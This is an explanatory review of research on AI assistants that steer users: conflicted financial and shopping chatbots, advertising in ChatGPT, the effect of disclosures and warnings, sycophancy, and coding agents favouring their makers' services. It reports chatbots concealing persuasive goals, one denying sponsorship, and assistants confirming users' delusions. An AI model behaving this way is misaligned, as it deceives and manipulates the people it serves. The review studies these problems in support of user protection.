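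| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial adviser, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could raise good choices by more than 20 points or cut them by almost 30, depending on its instructions. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better, it answered correctly 99 percent of the time, so its bad advice didn't come from poor arithmetic.

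Learning that the bank had a financial interest made no detectable difference. Greubel and colleagues conclude that disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough to protect investors. However, investors knew only that another participant, who represented the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. They didn't know the size of the bonus or which fund would trigger it. The experiment therefore shows that a vague conflict notice can fail. A more specific notice, such as "we earn more if you choose this fund, and we have told the assistant to recommend it", might work better.

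Lay advisers also moved investors towards the fund they were promoting, even though investors knew about their commission too. The bank's chatbot was more effective than they were, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers came close to the chatbots. When both promoted the worse fund, the difference between professionals and the two chatbots combined was under 4 points and not significant. Only 200 investors talked with a professional, so the experiment can't settle which is more persuasive. A chatbot with a conflict of interest may do about as much harm per customer as a professional with one, but a bank can offer the chatbot to every customer at once.

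It isn't clear why the chatbots outperformed the lay advisers. Investors most often sent a single message to either kind of adviser, and both kinds usually based their arguments on fees. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbots, rate how persuasive each conversation was. It rated the AI advice higher, and adjusting for its ratings shrank the gap between AI and human advisers from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini may prefer its own style, although a model from another company gave similar results. Even if the ratings are fair, they mostly repeat the finding that the AI's advice was more persuasive.

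Competence did not protect investors much. Those who put at least 67 units into the fund tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7 percent of them found the better provider without help. When either chatbot promoted the worse one, fewer than half did. Some may have simply looked for the lowest percentage fee, a rule of thumb that happened to work for the amount they had invested but that a chatbot could easily argue them out of. Among those who invested less, only 28.1 percent found the better provider alone, but 85.6 percent did when the bank's chatbot promoted it.

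At average market returns, the wrong choice cost someone who invested all 100 units about six pence, so few investors had a reason to check the arithmetic. People might take more care with their real savings. But a difference of a fraction of a percent in annual fees also looks too small to bother with, even though it adds up to a lot of money over thirty years.

Greubel and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't rely on the customer noticing anything. If an equivalent product never pays less and sometimes pays more, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it records a reason specific to that client. This would work for index funds, where anyone with the fee table can calculate which one pays more, but not for books or other products whose differences people value differently. The researchers also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction should trigger an audit, but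 this would be a weak signal. On a five-point scale, investors rated the chatbot with no stated owner 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

### Advertisements inside the reply

The experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to what people usually mean by advertising in a chatbot. Their system inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, chose a product related to the topic, and worked it into the answer. They gave 179 people everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some people saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

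About half of the people shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it (the paper gives both figures), while about 18 people typed a question or complaint about the advertising into the chat. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no. People who suspect that an adviser has a sponsor will often ask the adviser, so a label in the corner is of limited use if the chatbot then denies being sponsored.

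When the chatbot used GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models in the experiment, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with no advertisements. Some mistook the product links for references to sources. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled. These differences are uncertain because each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users.

In one case, the chatbot put a sentence about using the design platform Canva into a participant's cover letter. An employer who read the letter would have taken the advertisement for the applicant's own words.

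Two of the researchers later wrote in Inside Retail that the advertisements had influenced people's product choices. The evidence is mainly participants' own reports, since the experiment did not measure purchases. The experiment also advertised a product in every reply where one was remotely relevant. Commercial services may advertise less often, which would annoy people less but could make each advertisement harder to spot.

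### Advertising in the assistants people use

Microsoft began running advertisements in its Bing chatbot, now called Copilot, in 2023, and Inside Retail reports that Google has also experimented with them. Salvi and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Google had put advertisements into the AI summaries in its search results. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. This need not slant the advice, but what people tell an assistant when seeking advice can later help sellers reach them.

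OpenAI introduced advertising to ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The same announcement describes ChatGPT as a place where decisions take shape, which makes it attractive to advertisers.

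According to an OpenAI help page, the advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans, and not on accounts the company identifies as belonging to minors. Free users can also turn advertising off in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The system picks an advertisement to suit the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, may also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT. Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* gives the example of someone who discusses meals for a first marathon and then sees an advertisement for grocery delivery.

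OpenAI's main promise is that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, carry a label and appear apart from the answer. Advertisers cannot shape or rank what ChatGPT writes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post that appears in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

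If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT's advertisements are far more like the ones beside search results than the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, and the 61 percent figure would not apply to them. But users have to take the promise on trust because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, such a system is hard to audit without access to its objectives and logs. The promise also concerns what advertisers can do, while OpenAI itself now earns more from conversations that suit them. A rule against selling answers would not by itself stop that interest from affecting how the company develops its model, though there is no evidence here that it has.

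The separation between advertisements and other content can also weaken gradually. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Google's search advertisements once had a coloured background, which faded to white while the label shrank to a small "Ad". ChatGPT's advertisements started with a grey background and the word "Sponsored". Altman had once called advertising a last resort, so a company's position on advertising can change as its costs change.

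OpenAI has since added advertising formats that take up more of the user's attention. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it was testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. By November, users who asked for an image were seeing advertisements while they waited, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). One user noted that the advertisement he saw was unrelated to his conversation. These advertisements may be irritating, but they are easy to tell apart from advice.

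Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, could be harder to keep separate. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as agents that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* reports that the furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part, and that OpenAI's finance chief has called the existing advertisements below answers a "basic starting point". According to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*, the agents are labelled and kept separate from both ChatGPT's answers and the user's original chat.

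A Sponsored Agent is more open about who is behind it than the labelled chatbot in the book experiment, because the user clicks on a company's advertisement and knows whose agent is replying. But it also tries to persuade the user to buy something, in the same app where they get advice that is supposed to be independent. Someone who has just asked ChatGPT which sofa would suit a small flat may trust the retailer's agent more because they trust ChatGPT. An experiment could test this by offering people the same sales agent on the retailer's website and inside ChatGPT, and comparing how often they buy.

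## Which disclosures and warnings weaken the influence?

People often follow an AI adviser much less when they learn what its operator has instructed it to argue, or how often it gets things wrong. Learning that the adviser is an AI makes little difference. "Sponsored" labels barely protected the book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, and a notice of the bank's own interest had no detectable effect on the investors Greubel and colleagues studied. The evidence on general warnings about bias is mixed.

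### Knowing that the adviser is an AI

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether people would resist bad advice if they knew a machine had written it. The 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the number. Higher reports paid more, from 50 pence for a one to £3 for a six, though only a random tenth of participants received the money. Nobody could check individual reports, but honest ones would average 3.5 across a group. Before rolling, most participants read a short text urging them either to lie or to be honest. The text came from either another person or GPT-J, an early open-source language model that the researchers had trained on people's advice.

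People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying. People who read AI advice to lie reported 4.59 on average if they didn't know its source and 4.61 if they did. Human advice to lie had about the same effect, and advice to be honest had no effect.

The people who "didn't know" had still read that there was a 50 percent chance an algorithm had written the text. The experiment therefore compares them with people who knew the source for certain, and provides less evidence about people who have never considered that a machine might be involved. Even with the disclosure, no reader learned that the people who wrote the model's training texts could earn a bonus if a reader reported a six.

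Leib and colleagues suggest that people used the advice as an excuse to lie. Among participants who knew the source, those who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who had read advice to be honest (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale), whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Someone looking for an excuse has little reason to care who provides it. The source might matter more to someone who wants the right answer, so the die-rolling result alone can't show whether disclosing it weakens the influence of advice in general.

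In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about four policy proposals, labelled as AI-generated, labelled as human-written or unlabelled. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. The labels' lack of a significant effect held across age groups, political parties and levels of experience with AI.

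Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversation. Their chatbot shifted support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it identified it as AI. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label's effect being more than 3.7 points in either direction. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the participants who saw no label had also realised that they were talking to an AI.

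Some earlier research disagrees. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that studies commonly find people more sceptical of text labelled as AI-written and less persuaded by it. Much of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. In one study in the survey, people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. People can apparently rate an AI author lower and still move towards its conclusion, so lower ratings are poor evidence that a label protects people from the AI's influence.

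### Warnings that the adviser is biased

An AI writing assistant can influence people without appearing to advise them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

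Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two large experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. A total of 2,582 people wrote about societal issues, some of them with slanted autocomplete suggestions, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The attitudes of those who saw the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text.

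The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and explained it to others afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both approaches had protected people from misinformation in earlier research. The team modelled its messages on those in real AI applications, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. The notices that people already see may therefore also be ineffective.

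A warning about political bias did have an effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that a government in financial difficulty must balance its budget as a household would. One group saw no warning, and another read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and one of these also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party and read about his political donations and statements. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds in a three-round conversation, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

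With no warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the one about Altman, a 28 percent reduction in the effect. Among people who had held the view strongly, the share who completely reversed it dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general notice about AI bias reduced the effect significantly less than either partisan warning.

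People who read the partisan warnings learned which way the chatbot supposedly leaned, so they knew which arguments to doubt. The warning about Altman also made people write and argue more, which suggests that they were not simply ignoring the chatbot. But the warnings would have been a poor guide to how biased ChatGPT really was, because Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. Both groups became harder to persuade.

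### Telling people how often the adviser is wrong

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of disclosing an AI's error rate, which is more specific than a warning that mistakes are possible. It used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants, who earned money for correct answers, guessed who was honest in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses and could change their own. The researchers built three AI advisers, which were right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

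When people did not know how poor the 20 percent adviser was, its advice made them significantly less accurate than their own first guesses. When they knew, they relied on it less and it no longer lowered their accuracy. The 60 percent adviser improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew its record, and the 40 percent adviser didn't help in either case. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that participants had assumed the poor advisers were better than they were, so the true figure changed their behaviour, while the good adviser's record was roughly what they expected. The label on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot may have failed for the same reason, since it confirmed what people already believed.

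The researchers chose a separate set of transcripts for each adviser, based on whether GPT-4 had answered them correctly. People also found the poor adviser's transcripts hard, and did worse than chance on them without help. Differences between advisers therefore reflect both the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the task. This doesn't affect the main comparison, which is between people who were told the poor adviser's accuracy rate and people who had the same adviser but weren't told.

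Disclosing the rate helped people ignore bad advice, but they did not make full use of that information. If an adviser picks the honest contestant only 20 percent of the time, one of the other two is the honest one 80 percent of the time. Someone who chose between those two at random would therefore be right 40 percent of the time.

The wording of an error rate might matter too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked 175 students to diagnose a made-up disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in tissue samples. An AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours. Some students read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and some read no figure. The students then diagnosed more samples without the AI.

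| Information about the AI | Errors on the affected mix, with AI | Errors on the same mix, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing an AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. Students who read about the risk of error made fewer errors on average than those who read about accuracy, but the difference was not significant. The clearest result was that students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the trials in which the AI was wrong. The groups did not differ significantly once they worked without the AI.

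Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read no figure came closest, even though they had followed its errors most often. Their average estimate was 22 percent, and the true rate was 17 percent. They had evidently noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this did not do enough to stop them from following its mistaken recommendations. An early warning may have worked more by making students look harder at each sample than by teaching them the error rate.

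In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also reduced the bias that people picked up. In a third experiment, people who had both an AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without an AI.

### Exposing the aim and the tactics

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's most effective disclosure was a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The card cut the average shift in attitudes to 6.3 points. People who read it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become noticeably angrier. The researchers estimated some protective effect for each of the 60 policies.

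Because the card combined several disclosures, it is unclear which of them mattered. The order to conceal the goal may account for much of the card's effect, since it is evidence of bad faith. A company that published its chatbot's aim would presumably drop such an order, and the aim alone might not make people as wary.

Smith and colleagues went further and exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics as it used them. They had 488 people discuss a subject they were unsure about with a chatbot that steered them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained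 how it might influence the reader and what hidden incentive it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position and people with it moved 3.3, a reduction of 78 percent. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less and saw its advice as more biased.

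People's confidence in the belief they had discussed rose by about 11 points, with or without DISARM. DISARM made people less willing to act on the advice, but it reduced their trust more. Fewer than 5 percent of messages from people with DISARM challenged the chatbot's intent, while 28 percent argued with what it had said and about 40 percent showed no resistance. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's position, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

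DISARM could name the tactics reliably only because the researchers had made the chatbot plan each one before writing its reply, and the interface read those plans. The researchers also tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. The 78 percent is therefore what a warning system can achieve when it can read the chatbot's plans. A browser extension that saw only the conversation would miss some tactics and flag sentences that contain none.

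People who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them might also have reported less change because that seemed the sensible answer. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs only just before and just after the conversation. Neither they nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr know whether people would keep paying attention to such disclosures if they saw them every day.

### Why do some warnings fail?

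A warning can give people a reason to doubt the AI's advice without giving them a better answer. This would explain why a general warning worked for Vicente and Matute's students, who could check every recommendation against the cells on the screen, but not for people writing about a societal issue. Participants in the lie-detection experiment also had an alternative, because they had recorded their own guess before seeing the AI's.

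But disclosure halved the influence of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, even though people discussing policy with it had no answer on the screen to check it against. Once they knew they were hearing one side, they could at least stay closer to their original view. The people writing with slanted suggestions presumably had earlier views too, so the lack of a better answer can't be the whole explanation.

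Another possibility is that people underestimate their own susceptibility. According to Scientific American, participants in the autocomplete experiments tended not to notice that their thinking had changed. Someone who doesn't feel any influence may accept that the assistant is biased and still see no need to correct her own opinion. DISARM makes the influence harder to overlook by pointing to a phrase she has just read. One person in the pilot study reported sensing that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the tags appeared. None of these experiments tested whether warnings are least effective for people who think they are immune, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

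Disclosure could even backfire if people take an admission of self-interest as a sign of honesty. Smith and colleagues warn that disclosure may lead people to give biased advice too much weight and feel more pressure to follow it. They cite two studies of disclosure from before chatbots. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) concerns the perverse effects of disclosing conflicts of interest, and *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) concerns people's greater compliance with advice they distrust.

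The pressure to follow advice after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest may be weaker when the adviser is a machine. A client who rejects a recommendation just after hearing about the adviser's commission may feel that she is accusing him of dishonesty, and she has less reason to worry about offending a chatbot. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, however, lay advisers were, if anything, less persuasive than the bank's chatbot when investors knew that both had a financial interest, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of disclosure on advice from people.

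The newer AI experiments show little sign that candour improves people's opinion of a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants felt colder towards the chatbot after reading its instructions, and DISARM's users thought their chatbot was less ethical. In both cases, though, the disclosure came from outside the conversation and exposed something the chatbot was concealing. People might respond more warmly to an assistant that volunteers its sponsor's name in a friendly tone.

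An AI assistant could also adapt to the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately gave their chatbot no information about what participants had read, so it argued the same way with everyone. But in the book-shopping experiment, the model sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A company that controls both the notice and the assistant could have the assistant explain the notice away. Experiments with a chatbot that can't adapt would then overstate how well the notice protects people.

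### The cost to honest advisers

Warnings can also make people distrust good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, so people whom the warnings made harder to persuade kept more of their misconceptions. The strongest warning also lowered participants' trust in AI chatbots generally, their willingness to have another conversation with one and their support for politicians who use AI to gather information.

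Source labels can also harm an adviser that has done nothing wrong. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which people disliked vaccine messages more when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a health authority, even though an AI could write effective ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no such effect from an AI label, but disclosing the chatbot's intent made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties against it. They point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and would face the same reaction. An organisation that voluntarily discloses its intent could then lose out to one that stays quiet or misleads people about its aims, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

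Accuracy rates seem to avoid much of this problem. They let people distinguish a good adviser from a bad one, whereas a general warning casts the same doubt on both. The best adviser in the lie-detection experiment lost no influence when people learned its record, and Vicente and Matute's students performed equally well with and without the warning on samples where the AI was right.

Much advice has no agreed correct answer, which makes its error rate hard to report. A bank could test its chatbot and report that it gets fees wrong in one answer out of twenty. It would be much harder to calculate how often the chatbot describes a risky fund too favorably, because someone would have to decide what a fair description is.

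## Do assistants in ordinary use steer people without saying so?

Assistants in ordinary use can steer people even when no researcher has assigned the assistant a position to promote, for at least three reasons. The company that builds a product on the model (the operator) may write instructions that users never see. The model may have picked up a tendency in training. Or the user may want approval, which the assistant supplies.

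In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who notice ChatGPT flattering them blame its training, some suspect a business decision to keep people engaged, and some blame themselves. They can only guess, because the reply may look the same whatever the cause. If a bank's chatbot praises a risky fund, a woman with $1,000 to invest can't tell whether the bank told it to, whether the model tends to favour such funds, or whether it is echoing her remark that she doesn't mind some risk.

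### Instructions from the operator

*The Quiet Bundling*, a post on the Free Systems newsletter, describes a university class whose teacher used Claude Code to build a panel of AI models from five companies, with one as chairman. Claude Code repeatedly made Claude the chairman, an early hint of how much an operator's additions can matter.

The researchers then gave coding agents 25 unfinished programs, each of which needed to call an AI model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80 percent of the time when running inside Claude Code, but only 22 percent of the time without it, when it usually preferred OpenAI's. When the prompt described OpenAI's kit as faster and better documented, Claude chose Anthropic's kit 88 percent of the time inside Claude Code and 16 percent without it. In a separate test, the agent had to choose a model to act as a judge, and the prompt recommended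 a competitor. Claude chose itself 92 percent of the time inside Claude Code and 7 percent without it.

Claude Code supplies the model with background instructions and a list of "skills", one of which covers Anthropic's tools. The description of that skill explains when to use the skill and contains no instruction to prefer Anthropic. But in one run, the model's written reasoning included the description as a reason to choose Anthropic, just after noting that OpenAI did better on the benchmarks.

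The comparison is good evidence that something in Claude Code changed the model's choices. It is weaker evidence about which part did so, because the researchers removed the whole wrapper at once. It also doesn't show that Anthropic intended the result. Programmers who see which kit the finished code uses can't tell from the code that the same model would usually have picked a different one without the wrapper.

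### Coding agents and their makers' services

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, chose OpenAI's kit in essentially every run when the prompt listed no options. That alone doesn't prove bias, since a model may pick its maker's service because the service is popular. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, allowed for this by comparing models whose makers have ties to a cloud service with models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no ties to the services in the test:

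Bias = how often a model picks its maker's services − how often the unaffiliated models pick those same services

In a task about passing messages between programs, for example, Amazon's models chose Amazon's service and every other model chose Google's. Amazon's models get a bias score for that task, but Google's don't, because the unaffiliated models also chose Google's service.

Across 20 kinds of task, six of the ten affiliated models showed a significant bias when they wrote single pieces of code. The largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When seven of these models worked as agents and built ten-file projects, all seven favoured their makers' services, by up to 39.2 points. In single pieces of code, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services less often than the unaffiliated models did, but as an agent it chose them 16.3 points more often.

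An agent's first choice also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, about 90 percent of its choices in later files were also Google services, even though those files did unrelated jobs. If a programmer questions only the last of these choices, switching may already be expensive, and whoever runs the software afterwards bears the cost.

Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably remove the bias. Catal and colleagues stress that they measured what the models chose, not why, so their results are not evidence that any company planned the bias. It might instead come from training data that contained more of the maker's own documentation. The study included no Anthropic models.

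The preference isn't universal, either. *DecisionBench* (2026) recorded which models an agent chose when it could delegate parts of a job. GPT-5.5 picked other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though it made only 52 such choices. Anthropic's models showed no preference for Anthropic models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked Google's models less often than chance.

### Agreeing with the user

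Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. This training can encourage sycophancy if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models abandoned a correct answer in 14.7 percent of cases after the user objected.

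A user may take an assistant's agreement for a second opinion because she can't see that it might have argued the opposite if she had leaned the other way.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how much this affects people's choices. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to split money between savings and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either chose immediately or first chatted for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. One imitated an ordinary assistant, while the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning.

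The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the leaning than one that did not. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent predicted that such a chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

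The ordinary chatbot drew people back from their initial leanings. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Chatting with it reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people have overlooked, and that a point against someone's leaning is more likely to be new to them than a point for it.

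With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent and the pull back towards the middle disappeared. People's choices did not differ significantly from those they made with no chat. This chatbot reduced errors less than the ordinary one did, though the difference was not always significant, and it left people more certain of their choices. Extra sycophancy in this experiment therefore did harm mostly by making the chatbot less helpful, and also by giving people some unwarranted confidence.

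Few people are emotionally invested in how to split a budget between two goods, so these tasks probably gave participants little reason to seek approval. They may have more reason to seek it after a quarrel with a friend. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) covers two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts of this kind, some invented and some from the participants' own lives. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, people were less willing to repair a relationship after sycophantic advice than after advice from an AI that avoided taking their side. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have been more willing with no AI.

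The topic may also affect whether people want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which concerns personal dilemmas, most people who were offered a choice picked a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

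### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a third research group. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations, rate them and summarise common patterns.

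The ratings covered three ways a conversation might lead someone astray. It could distort the person's beliefs about the world, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. Claude could distort her beliefs by confirming her suspicion without question, or replace her value judgments by telling her to put self-protection ahead of talking things through. If Claude writes an angry message that she sends unchanged, it may lead her to act against her values.

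Sharma and colleagues rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counted as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user routinely hands moral judgment to Claude |
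| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Distorted actions had the lower of the two rates given in news reports, 1 in 6,000 compared with 1 in 1,300. But moderate cases, in which someone regularly leaves significant decisions to Claude, were more common for actions than for beliefs or values. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

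When Claude put someone's beliefs at risk, it usually did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by making things up. In some severe cases, people described everyday events as signs of a conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Many users kept returning for more validation and built on each answer.

Anthropic concludes that these users were not passive victims of manipulation, because they asked for what Claude gave them. This fairly describes someone who tells Claude to write her messages. It fits less well when someone asks "am I wrong?", because she may want an honest answer and not know that the assistant tends to take her side.

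Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. These ratings came from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, so they may not reflect users in general. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

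Training models on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this by having Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and using a model that predicts human preferences to pick the best. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as answers chosen without the model. Selecting answers this way did not increase the problem as much as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did little to reduce it.

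Among the rated conversations, risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, and the researchers couldn't identify a cause. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude. Users may also have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes as models improved, which would make risky conversations a larger share of those rated.

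### What the transcripts leave out

Transcripts usually end before the person makes a decision. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they learned what someone did next only if the person mentioned it in the same chat. They found signs that people had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and of distorted action in 0.018 percent. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

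The researchers consider these figures a probable minimum, because most people who regret a decision won't return to tell the chatbot. But it isn't known whether Claude changed the decisions being counted. Someone who regrets an angry message might have written an equally angry one herself, and there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't use Claude. The transcripts also contain only one side of a quarrel. A partner whom Claude labels "toxic" can't correct the account, and may never learn why the relationship ended.

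The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could label a moderate conversation severe. The study supports the conclusion that such conversations occur regularly and are concentrated in personal matters. It can't establish how many decisions they changed, and other companies' assistants may behave differently.

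### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also ruled out steering people by selective emphasis.

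OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets developers and users override its defaults but not its fixed rules. Maginative reports that a developer may set content preferences or give the assistant a specialised role, but may not have it pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A bank could presumably build an assistant that openly recommends the bank's own funds, but not one that favours them while claiming to compare the whole market impartially. It is less clear how the rule applies to a coding agent that favours its maker's services without being told to.

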